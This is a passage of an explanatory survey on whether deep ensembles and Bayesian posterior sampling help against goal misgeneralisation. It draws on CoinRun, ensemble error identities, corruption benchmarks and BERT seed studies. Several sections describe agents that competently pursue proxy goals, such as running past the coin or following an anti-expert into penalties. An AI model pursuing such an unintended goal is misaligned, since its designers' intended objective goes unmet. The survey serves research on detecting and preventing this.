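# Do Ensembles of Neural Networks Reduce Misgeneralisation, and What Does Bayesian Posterior Sampling Add?

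## What are misgeneralisation, deep ensembles and posterior sampling?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the training data. Many settings of the weights can match the same data, and two networks that agree on every training example can still give different answers on other kinds of input. *Misgeneralisation* is behaviour that is right on the training data but wrong on new inputs, because the network learned a different rule from the intended one.

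One remedy is to train several networks, then average their outputs or check where they disagree. Another, from Bayesian statistics, is to draw networks at random in proportion to how probable their weights are given the data. Either remedy might improve predictions, flag unreliable ones, or support a proof that errors stay below some bound. A method can do one of these without doing the others.

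### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

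The reward was correct throughout, but on the training levels "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" require the same moves. The *intended rule* is the one the designers wanted, and a *proxy rule* is one that agrees with it on the training data but differs elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to distinguish misgeneralisation from misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing, though a system can have both faults.

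The CoinRun agent could have learned more than one proxy, such as moving right or running to the wall. To check which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". However, the part of the same system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different proxies. Saying that the agent ignores the coin is also a slight exaggeration, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

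The failure largely went away when the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels. That suggests the network could learn the intended rule but had lacked data that distinguished it from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this in a theorem. A level is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy is not a best way of pursuing the true goal. Suppose that training finds a policy (a way of choosing actions) whose average score is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, then some policy meets that standard in training and pursues the proxy outright in use. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training will find it depends on factors the theorem leaves out. In CoinRun, randomising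 the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to avoid most of the damage.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one of a kind that the training data did not cover.

### A wrong goal or a loss of competence?

Many systems lose competence on OOD inputs. *Goal misgeneralisation* is a narrower kind of failure, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained beside an expert bot that always visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they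 replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It would have scored about zero by doing nothing. AI safety researchers single out goal misgeneralisation because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that has lost its competence.

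Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure fairly exactly by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following a fixed table of reactions. They tested this on paths through a small grid, built to imitate each kind of failure. The probability of the goal-seeking explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, compared with 0.07 for paths that broke down. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge from the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

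Misgeneralisation can also occur without a game or a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns. Each example included questions about the unknown values before the answer. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" The proxy here was to ask at least one question before answering.

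It is hard to guess from the training data which proxy a network will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour. But colour mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

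Shah and colleagues trace the outcome to two causes. One is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network design and training method to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. The other is chance, including the random starting weights. Ensembles rely on chance, because a second run may learn a different rule. If inductive bias dominates, every run will learn the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents misgeneralised consistently across random starts, which suggests that training several agents on CoinRun may not fix the problem.

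### How to build a deep ensemble

A *deep ensemble* is several networks of one design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network is a *member*. The recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and for a classifier it goes as follows:

1. Choose a network design and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which a forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, already qualifies.
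2. Make M copies of the network and give each its own random starting weights. The suggested default is M = 5.
3. Train every copy on the whole dataset, shuffled afresh for each, with no exchange between the copies.
4. For a new input x, take the probability that each member gives to each label y, and average with equal weights:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x, wₘ)

Here wₘ stands for the weights of member m. The original method included an optional step of training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the method without this step.

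Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and neural networks do better with more data. The members of a deep ensemble therefore all train on the full dataset, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. This matters for misgeneralisation because if the coin is always on the right in the training data, all five members are trained only on examples with the coin on the right.

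An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computing of a single network, in training and in use. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted better *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. They also wanted members to be less confident on OOD inputs, but neither goal is the same as learning the intended rule.

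### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian approach does not look for one best setting of the weights. It starts from a *prior*, p(w), a probability distribution over weights before any data come in; a common choice is a bell curve around zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the *posterior*:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The denominator p(D) only makes the posterior integrate to one. Weights have high posterior probability if they fit the data and had a reasonable prior probability.

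It is worth running CoinRun through this formula. Take a supervised version, in which a network learns to predict a good player's next move, and suppose that only two kinds of network fit the training levels, those that head for the coin and those that head right. If both kinds fit equally well, their likelihoods are equal and cancel, which leaves

p(coin rule|D) / p(right rule|D) = p(coin rule) / p(right rule)

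where the probability of a rule is the total probability of all the weight settings that implement it. The data have done nothing to separate the two, and the prior settles the matter. If the prior favours "head right" by nine to one, then so does the posterior. Bayes' rule offers no protection against a prior that leans towards the proxy. What it does do is keep the intended rule in play, at one draw in ten, where an ordinary training run ends with one network and usually one rule.

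To predict, a Bayesian averages over all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the *Bayesian model average*:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for neural networks, because it runs over millions of dimensions and the posterior doesn't resemble any standard distribution. It has many separate peaks (modes) that correspond to different solutions. According to *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021), researchers typically have enough compute to evaluate only about 10 to 100 points in that space. They therefore usually draw a modest number of networks from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average their predictions with equal weights. This is the same averaging as in step 4 of the ensemble recipe, and only the source of the networks differs.

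Four methods for getting the draws come up repeatedly in this field.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior and recording its position at intervals. It is the usual reference standard because its samples come from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, but a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on fairly small networks.

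*Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* adds a controlled amount of random noise to ordinary training steps, so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling. Each step uses only a small batch of data, so the method needs much less computation than HMC. But its samples are biased, because the batches add their own noise and the method skips HMC's check on whether to accept each move.

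*Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The fitted distribution tends to cover a single peak of the posterior.

The *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, so it too describes only one peak. The width of the bell curve depends on how sharply the loss curves at those weights.

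Even if the integral could be computed exactly, Bayesian model averaging would not be guaranteed to be robust when the model's assumptions fail under a distribution shift, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted in their original paper. A provable bound requires additional assumptions, chiefly about the prior.

### Averaging outputs and flagging disagreement

There are two ways to use a set of networks, however it was obtained. Averaging the networks' outputs may give a better prediction than a single network would. Flagging treats inputs on which the networks disagree as suspect, so that the system can stop, act cautiously or ask a person.

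Averaging an ensemble's predictions can fail to correct a mistake even when disagreement among the members reveals it. For example, suppose the coin is to the left, and four of five members assign probability 0.9 to going right while the fifth assigns 0.1. The average is 0.74, so the averaged agent makes the same mistake as before, but a system that monitored disagreement would have detected the split.

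Measuring the split takes a little care, because an uncertain average can arise in two ways. The members may each be unsure, or they may each be confident in different answers. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, helps to separate these. For two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. *Disagreement* is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions:

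disagreement(x) = H[(1/M) Σₘ p(y|x, wₘ)] − (1/M) Σₘ H[p(y|x, wₘ)]

If two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same answer, their mean is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both members give 0.5, the mean and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero.

| Members' probabilities | Mean | Entropy of mean (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
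|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. Their difference corresponds to statisticians' distinction between *epistemic uncertainty*, which is about which rule is right and could be removed by more data, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from noise in the world and remains however much data one collects. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads are uncertain about the toss but do not disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention and depends on the class of models one chooses. They also report criticism that the measure can understate epistemic uncertainty when the ensemble is small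 and there are many possible answers. This is partly because M members can produce at most log₂ M bits of disagreement.

The bottom row is the worrying case for misgeneralisation. When both members have learned to run right, they are confident and agree, so the measure is zero whether or not they are correct.

The measure comes from active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed choosing the input on which networks drawn from the posterior disagree most, and called this BALD. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) used the same measure to pick the galaxies most worth labelling. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the label. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*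 (2022) points out that the measure can be computed without Bayesian inference, and that the non-Bayesian literature calls it query-by-committee. The same test can therefore be applied to an ordinary ensemble and to a set of HMC samples.

The remaining question is whether it matters much how the networks were produced. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian networks. Wilson and Izmailov object strongly to that label. They argue that separate training runs tend to land on different peaks of the posterior, and so approximate the Bayesian model average better than many methods called Bayesian, even though the networks need not be true posterior samples. If separately trained networks are already roughly posterior samples, which is disputed, explicit sampling may add little while requiring much more computation. If they are not, the posterior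 may give real weight to rules that ordinary training seldom or never finds. Whether that matters for safety was at issue in a 2024 dispute over a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

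## Does averaging an ensemble improve predictions when conditions change?

Averaging the outputs of several networks usually improves predictions, both on familiar inputs and under distribution shift. The gain depends on how much the networks' mistakes differ. For squared error, it can be calculated exactly from the differences between their predictions.

Suppose the true value is 5 and two networks predict 3 and 5. Their squared errors are 4 and 0, so the mean member error is 2. The averaged prediction is 4, which has a squared error of only 1. The difference is the *spread*, the mean squared distance of the members from their own average, which here is also 1. For M members with predictions fₘ, average f̄ and true value y,

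(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the mean squared error of its members minus their spread. This follows from writing each fₘ − y as (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The average cross term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The derivation doesn't depend on where the input came from, so the identity also holds for OOD inputs.

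| Predictions (truth is 5) | Mean member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the true value is 5, networks that predict 3 and 7 are each off by 2, but their average is correct because the errors cancel. Averaging two networks that both predict 3 doesn't reduce the error.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it compares the ensemble with its average member. In the top row, one member was exactly right and averaging introduced an error, though in practice nobody knows beforehand which member will be right. Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the correct answer, but it measures only the error that averaging removed, not the error that remains.

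Classifiers have a similar guarantee. They output probabilities, and the usual training loss is the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. For any convex loss φ, Jensen's inequality states that

φ(average of the predictions) ≤ average of φ(each prediction)

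If one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. Their averaged probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. If both give 0.1, the loss is 2.30 with or without averaging. The *Brier score*, another convex loss, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others), so the gain from averaging is again exactly the spread, summed over the labels.

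### Gains on clean and corrupted images

In the original deep ensembles paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mostly measured accuracy when conditions did not change. They trained up to ten networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. One network mislabelled 22.2% of test images, five together mislabelled 19.1% and ten mislabelled 18.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks. The log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five, equivalent to about 16% more probability on the correct label for a typical image.

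Their results on ten regression datasets were more mixed. Ensembles of five networks roughly matched or beat two rival methods on log loss but sometimes did worse on squared error, perhaps because the networks had been trained to minimise log loss. The researchers did use unfamiliar inputs, such as letters shown to networks trained only on digits, to check whether the ensemble became less confident. It did, but none of the available answers was correct, so the test could not show whether averaging improves accuracy on shifted inputs.

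Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether ensembles improve predictions when conditions change, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. They then distorted the test images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network and with several remedies that need less computation. These included *temperature scaling*, which adjusts a trained network's confidence to fit held-out data, and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions.

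The table gives the median over the corrupted versions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Brier, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
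| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The ensemble also had the highest accuracy under shift. Its advantage in calibration was clearest where the corruption reduced performance most. The upper quartile of calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.288 for the single network, 0.174 for dropout and 0.110 for the ensemble. Five members provided most of the benefit, although accuracy and calibration kept improving slightly up to fifty members.

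There were exceptions. On handwritten digits, variational inference did best under strong shifts. On ad-click data, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the single network but about the same calibration error. Ensembles degrade more slowly than single networks, but every method got worse as the shift grew. In a task where the test data included DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on predictions made with at least 90% confidence.

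### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so the gain might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in the single network. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original, so they concluded that size did not explain the gain.

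Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different control. They looked for a single network that matched the ensemble on ordinary data, then tested whether the ensemble still did better on other data. In one comparison, they tested four copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, against one wider network of a similar type. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images on which networks do worse even though it was collected by the original procedure.

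The ensemble and the wider network could perform equally well on average but improve on different images, so the researchers also compared them image by image. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly fixed the same mistakes. These correlations are about as high as one would expect between two ensembles or between two large networks.

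Their broader test used *effective robustness*, which means higher accuracy on shifted data than a network's accuracy on familiar data would predict. The prediction comes from plotting many single networks by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. The points fall close to a line, so networks that are better on familiar data are predictably better on shifted data too. As an invented example, suppose single networks with 90% accuracy on familiar data get 75% on shifted data, and those with 94% get 81%. If averaging raises accuracy from 90% to 94% on familiar data and from 75% to 81% on shifted data, the ensemble is more accurate on both but not effectively robust, because a single network with 94% on familiar data would also get 81% on shifted data.

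Abe and colleagues drew the line with 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, then added ensembles of four networks. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and a calibration measure based on squared error. Mixing different designs in one ensemble did not change this.

They also asked why ensembles seem less certain on OOD images. Members disagree more on these images, but each member is also less certain on its own. Among images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and OOD images. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, gives more disagreement on OOD inputs even after a comparable adjustment, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true samples from the posterior.

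Abe and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues disagree partly because they asked different questions. Doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, still far fewer than an ensemble of ten has, and the wider network was not chosen to match the ensemble's accuracy. It is still odd that the extra width did not help at all under strong corruption. But Abe and colleagues tested more directly whether averaging gives special protection against shift, and they found none. They still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve a model, because training a single network that performs as well is not always easy.

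### A theory of why the two agree

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) explain the match for *random feature models*, which are simplified networks whose hidden units have fixed random weights. Training only adjusts how the output combines the hidden units. The model is *overparameterised* if it has more hidden units than training examples, which lets it fit every example exactly. Many combinations then fit the data, and the analysis assumes that training picks the one with the smallest weights, as gradient descent does here when it starts from zero.

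One such model's prediction equals that of an infinitely wide model plus an error that depends on which hidden units it drew. The key step of the proof is to show that this error averages to zero. An infinite ensemble therefore makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. This holds at every input, so it also holds under distribution shift.

The argument is approximate for models of finite size. Averaging M independent members divides the prediction's variance by M, and making one model M times as wide reduces its variance by about the same factor, so an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of hidden units should have similar errors. Dern and colleagues found this in random feature models and in ordinary neural networks trained to predict Californian house prices.

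The assumptions about the hidden units are fairly mild. Extreme values must be rare, and the units must be varied enough to fit any set of training labels. The most common unit, the ReLU, strictly breaks the second condition, but very close approximations to it do not. The exact result also requires training without a penalty on large weights. With a small penalty, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. With fewer hidden units than training examples, the equivalence fails and ensembling acts as a form of regularisation, which helps explain why ensembles had a good reputation with smaller models.

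Under the theory, the ensemble's spread measures how far the prediction would be expected to move if the model became infinitely wide. This matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, but not in general.

Ruben and colleagues studied the same models at about the same time under different assumptions, and also found that ensembles had little advantage over a larger single model. The more serious doubt is whether random features are a good guide to real networks, and Dern and colleagues accept that random features cannot fully explain them. Hidden units that never change cannot learn to detect shape in one run and colour in another, as a real network's hidden units can. The proof therefore does not cover ensembles whose members have learned different features, which is the case that matters most for misgeneralisation.

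### Newer comparisons

The advantage of ensembles over a single network of the same size has held up on images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the earlier comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on clean images to 55.8% at the strongest level of corruption. Deep ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated method in both conditions. BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights, gained little, and its members hardly disagreed.

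McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks on climate simulations to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. When networks trained on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 forecast for a warmer simulated future, their predictions got worse and the spread between them increased. This spread equals the gain in Brier score over the average member, so averaging helped most where the forecasts were deteriorating. The comparison doesn't show whether one larger network would have done as well.

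Graph neural networks, which handle data such as molecules or road maps, are a clear counterexample. In these networks, each node usually combines its own features with those of its neighbours, repeatedly. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five on eight datasets. In the main classification tasks, ensembling raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in the older work on images. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and reached 14% on one dataset. On the two datasets they tested under shift, the gains were as small or smaller, and ten members did no better than five.

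This happened because separately trained networks ended up making nearly the same predictions. Vieira and colleagues link this to the repeated mixing with neighbours, which smooths differences away, and they prove a bound on the spread that is consistent with this explanation. On a traffic-speed prediction task, the ensemble's log loss was 2.39, only slightly better than a single network's 2.51 and much worse than the 1.37 from guessing the same distribution for every road.

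Averaging improves calibration less reliably than it improves log loss. Averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence, which corrects overconfidence but can leave the ensemble underconfident if its members were already well calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes the evidence as contradictory. It cites one study in which ensembling performed better under shift than any single Bayesian method, and another, by Rahaman and Thiery, in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members. On one of the graph datasets, calibration error rose from 0.137 to 0.266 while log loss improved.

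Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but note that some single-network methods now detect OOD inputs about as well with less compute. Compute also limits what these comparisons can show about the largest current models. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), researchers often restrict deep ensembles to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch, because training or running several large pretrained models can take too much compute. ResNet-18, the network in the image and climate studies above, is small by current standards.

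### Scattered errors and shared errors

Since the members of a deep ensemble differ only by chance, one can treat them as independent draws from the range of networks that the training procedure might produce. At a given input, let b be the gap between the average prediction over that whole range and the truth, and let v be the variance of the predictions around their average. The expected squared error of an ensemble of M members is then

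b² + v/M

Suppose again that the truth is 5. If networks scatter around 5 with a variance of 5, one network has an expected squared error of 5 and an ensemble of five has 1. If they scatter around 3 with a variance of 1, one network also has an expected squared error of 5, but an ensemble of five has 4.2 and an infinite ensemble has 4. Averaging reduces only the error due to scatter, so the shared error, b², remains however many networks are added.

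Averaging can even do harm when the output is a choice between actions. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that the averaged agent does at least as well as its members do on average. In the earlier example of four members that give 0.9 to going right and a fifth that gives it 0.1, a member picked at random goes for the coin one time in five, but the averaged agent never does. Averaging still improves log loss, from a mean of 1.86 across the members to 1.35, so a researcher who looked only at log loss would conclude that averaging had helped.

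More generally, averaging makes an ensemble favour whatever rule most training runs learn. If each run has an 80% chance of learning the intended rule, and the members are equally confident, an ensemble of five follows it about 94% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the ensemble follows it only about 6% of the time, so a single network would do better. If every run learns the proxy rule, all members make the same error, and adding more will not reduce it.

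## What happens when the training data fit two different rules?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, an ensemble can correct for the proxy rule only if enough of its members happen to learn the intended one.

Suppose that each training run learns the intended rule with probability p and the proxy rule otherwise, and that five members vote. The majority follows the intended rule if at least three members have learned it, which has probability

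10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The factors 10, 5 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose which three, four or five members learned the intended rule. If p is 0.7, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right with probability 0.84. If p is 0.3, that probability is only 0.16.

| Chance that one run learns the intended rule | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | Chance that 5 members are not unanimous |
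|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

If p is the chance that a single network learns the intended rule, a majority vote of five networks raises the chance of following that rule by at most about 0.15, when p is near 0.76, and lowers it by at most the same amount, when p is near 0.24. Voting changes almost nothing when p is close to 0 or 1. With 25 members, the more common rule wins even more often than with five. Condorcet published the same arithmetic for juries in 1785. A split vote doesn't show which rule is right, because five members are as likely to split when p is 0.3 as when it is 0.7.

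The calculation holds even though the members share their training data, because the data affect p, and given p each run is a separate draw. A more serious simplification is the assumption that each network learns a single rule. Real networks can mix rules, so p may differ from one input to the next. Either way, the benefit of an ensemble depends on how often separate runs learn different rules and on which rule is more common.

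### How much do separate runs differ?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. It contrasts this with a structural failure, in which a proxy predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information that the lesion itself might not, so the most accurate network on that data had to use them. Retraining will not fix a structural failure, because every good run will have it, but a second run might do better if the procedure is only underspecified.

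D'Amour and colleagues tested how common underspecification is by retraining several kinds of network, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image network, had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

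They also used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies of the network gave different labels to 51% of these images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. But the copies were all about equally accurate on ObjectNet, at 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Networks that rely on the same poor features can still make different mistakes, so disagreement about labels is weak evidence that two networks have learned different rules.

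Their study of gender stereotypes is closer to misgeneralisation, because it measured reliance on a specific proxy. They pre-trained the language model BERT five times on general text, then trained each copy further (*fine-tuned* it) in 20 separate runs to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each network scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some networks therefore relied on the stereotype much more than others, although the task didn't require it.

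D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, in which the proxy was the ward's routine. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. In two networks that differed only in random seed, these changes to the data reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

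McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found even larger differences from a smaller source of randomness. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

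A simple proxy for this task is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the worst run scored 0% and the best 66%. The table covers the five kinds of sentence that McCoy and colleagues used as counterexamples to this proxy. They did not combine their networks, so the last column is calculated on the assumption that a run's chance of being right is the same on every example of a given kind.

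| Sentence type | Worst run | Best run | Mean | Calculated majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 33% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 41% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The mean is below 50% in every row, so under that assumption voting would make all five results worse. Voting could still help if the successes were concentrated on particular examples that most runs got right. The runs clearly differed on the first four kinds of sentence, but nearly all of them failed on passives.

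On swapped sentences, the best single run did much better than the calculated vote. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' warning that averaging networks "is not guaranteed" to beat a careful choice of one. But the ordinary test cannot identify the best run. Someone has to write a test on which the two rules give different answers, and to do that they must at least suspect what the proxy might be. D'Amour and colleagues add that the two approaches can be combined by first discarding the networks that fail such a test and then averaging the rest.

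McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pre-training were repeated as well. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this. Two networks that shared pre-training and differed only in fine-tuning agreed on 88% of the test sentences that contradict the proxy and 94% of ordinary sentences. When pre-training differed too, agreement fell to 82% and 90% respectively. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one pre-trained model several times is therefore less varied than one that repeats the whole process, though it takes far less compute.

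The largest BERT model in these studies has 340 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models. Nobody is likely to pre-train a leading model 100 times to measure how much the results vary, so it is hard to know how well these findings apply to models of that size.

### Agents that pursue different goals

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, consistently across seeds. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this case with many more agents. They simplified the maze so that training an agent on a graphics processor took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, then trained 100 agents that differed only in seed. The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels.

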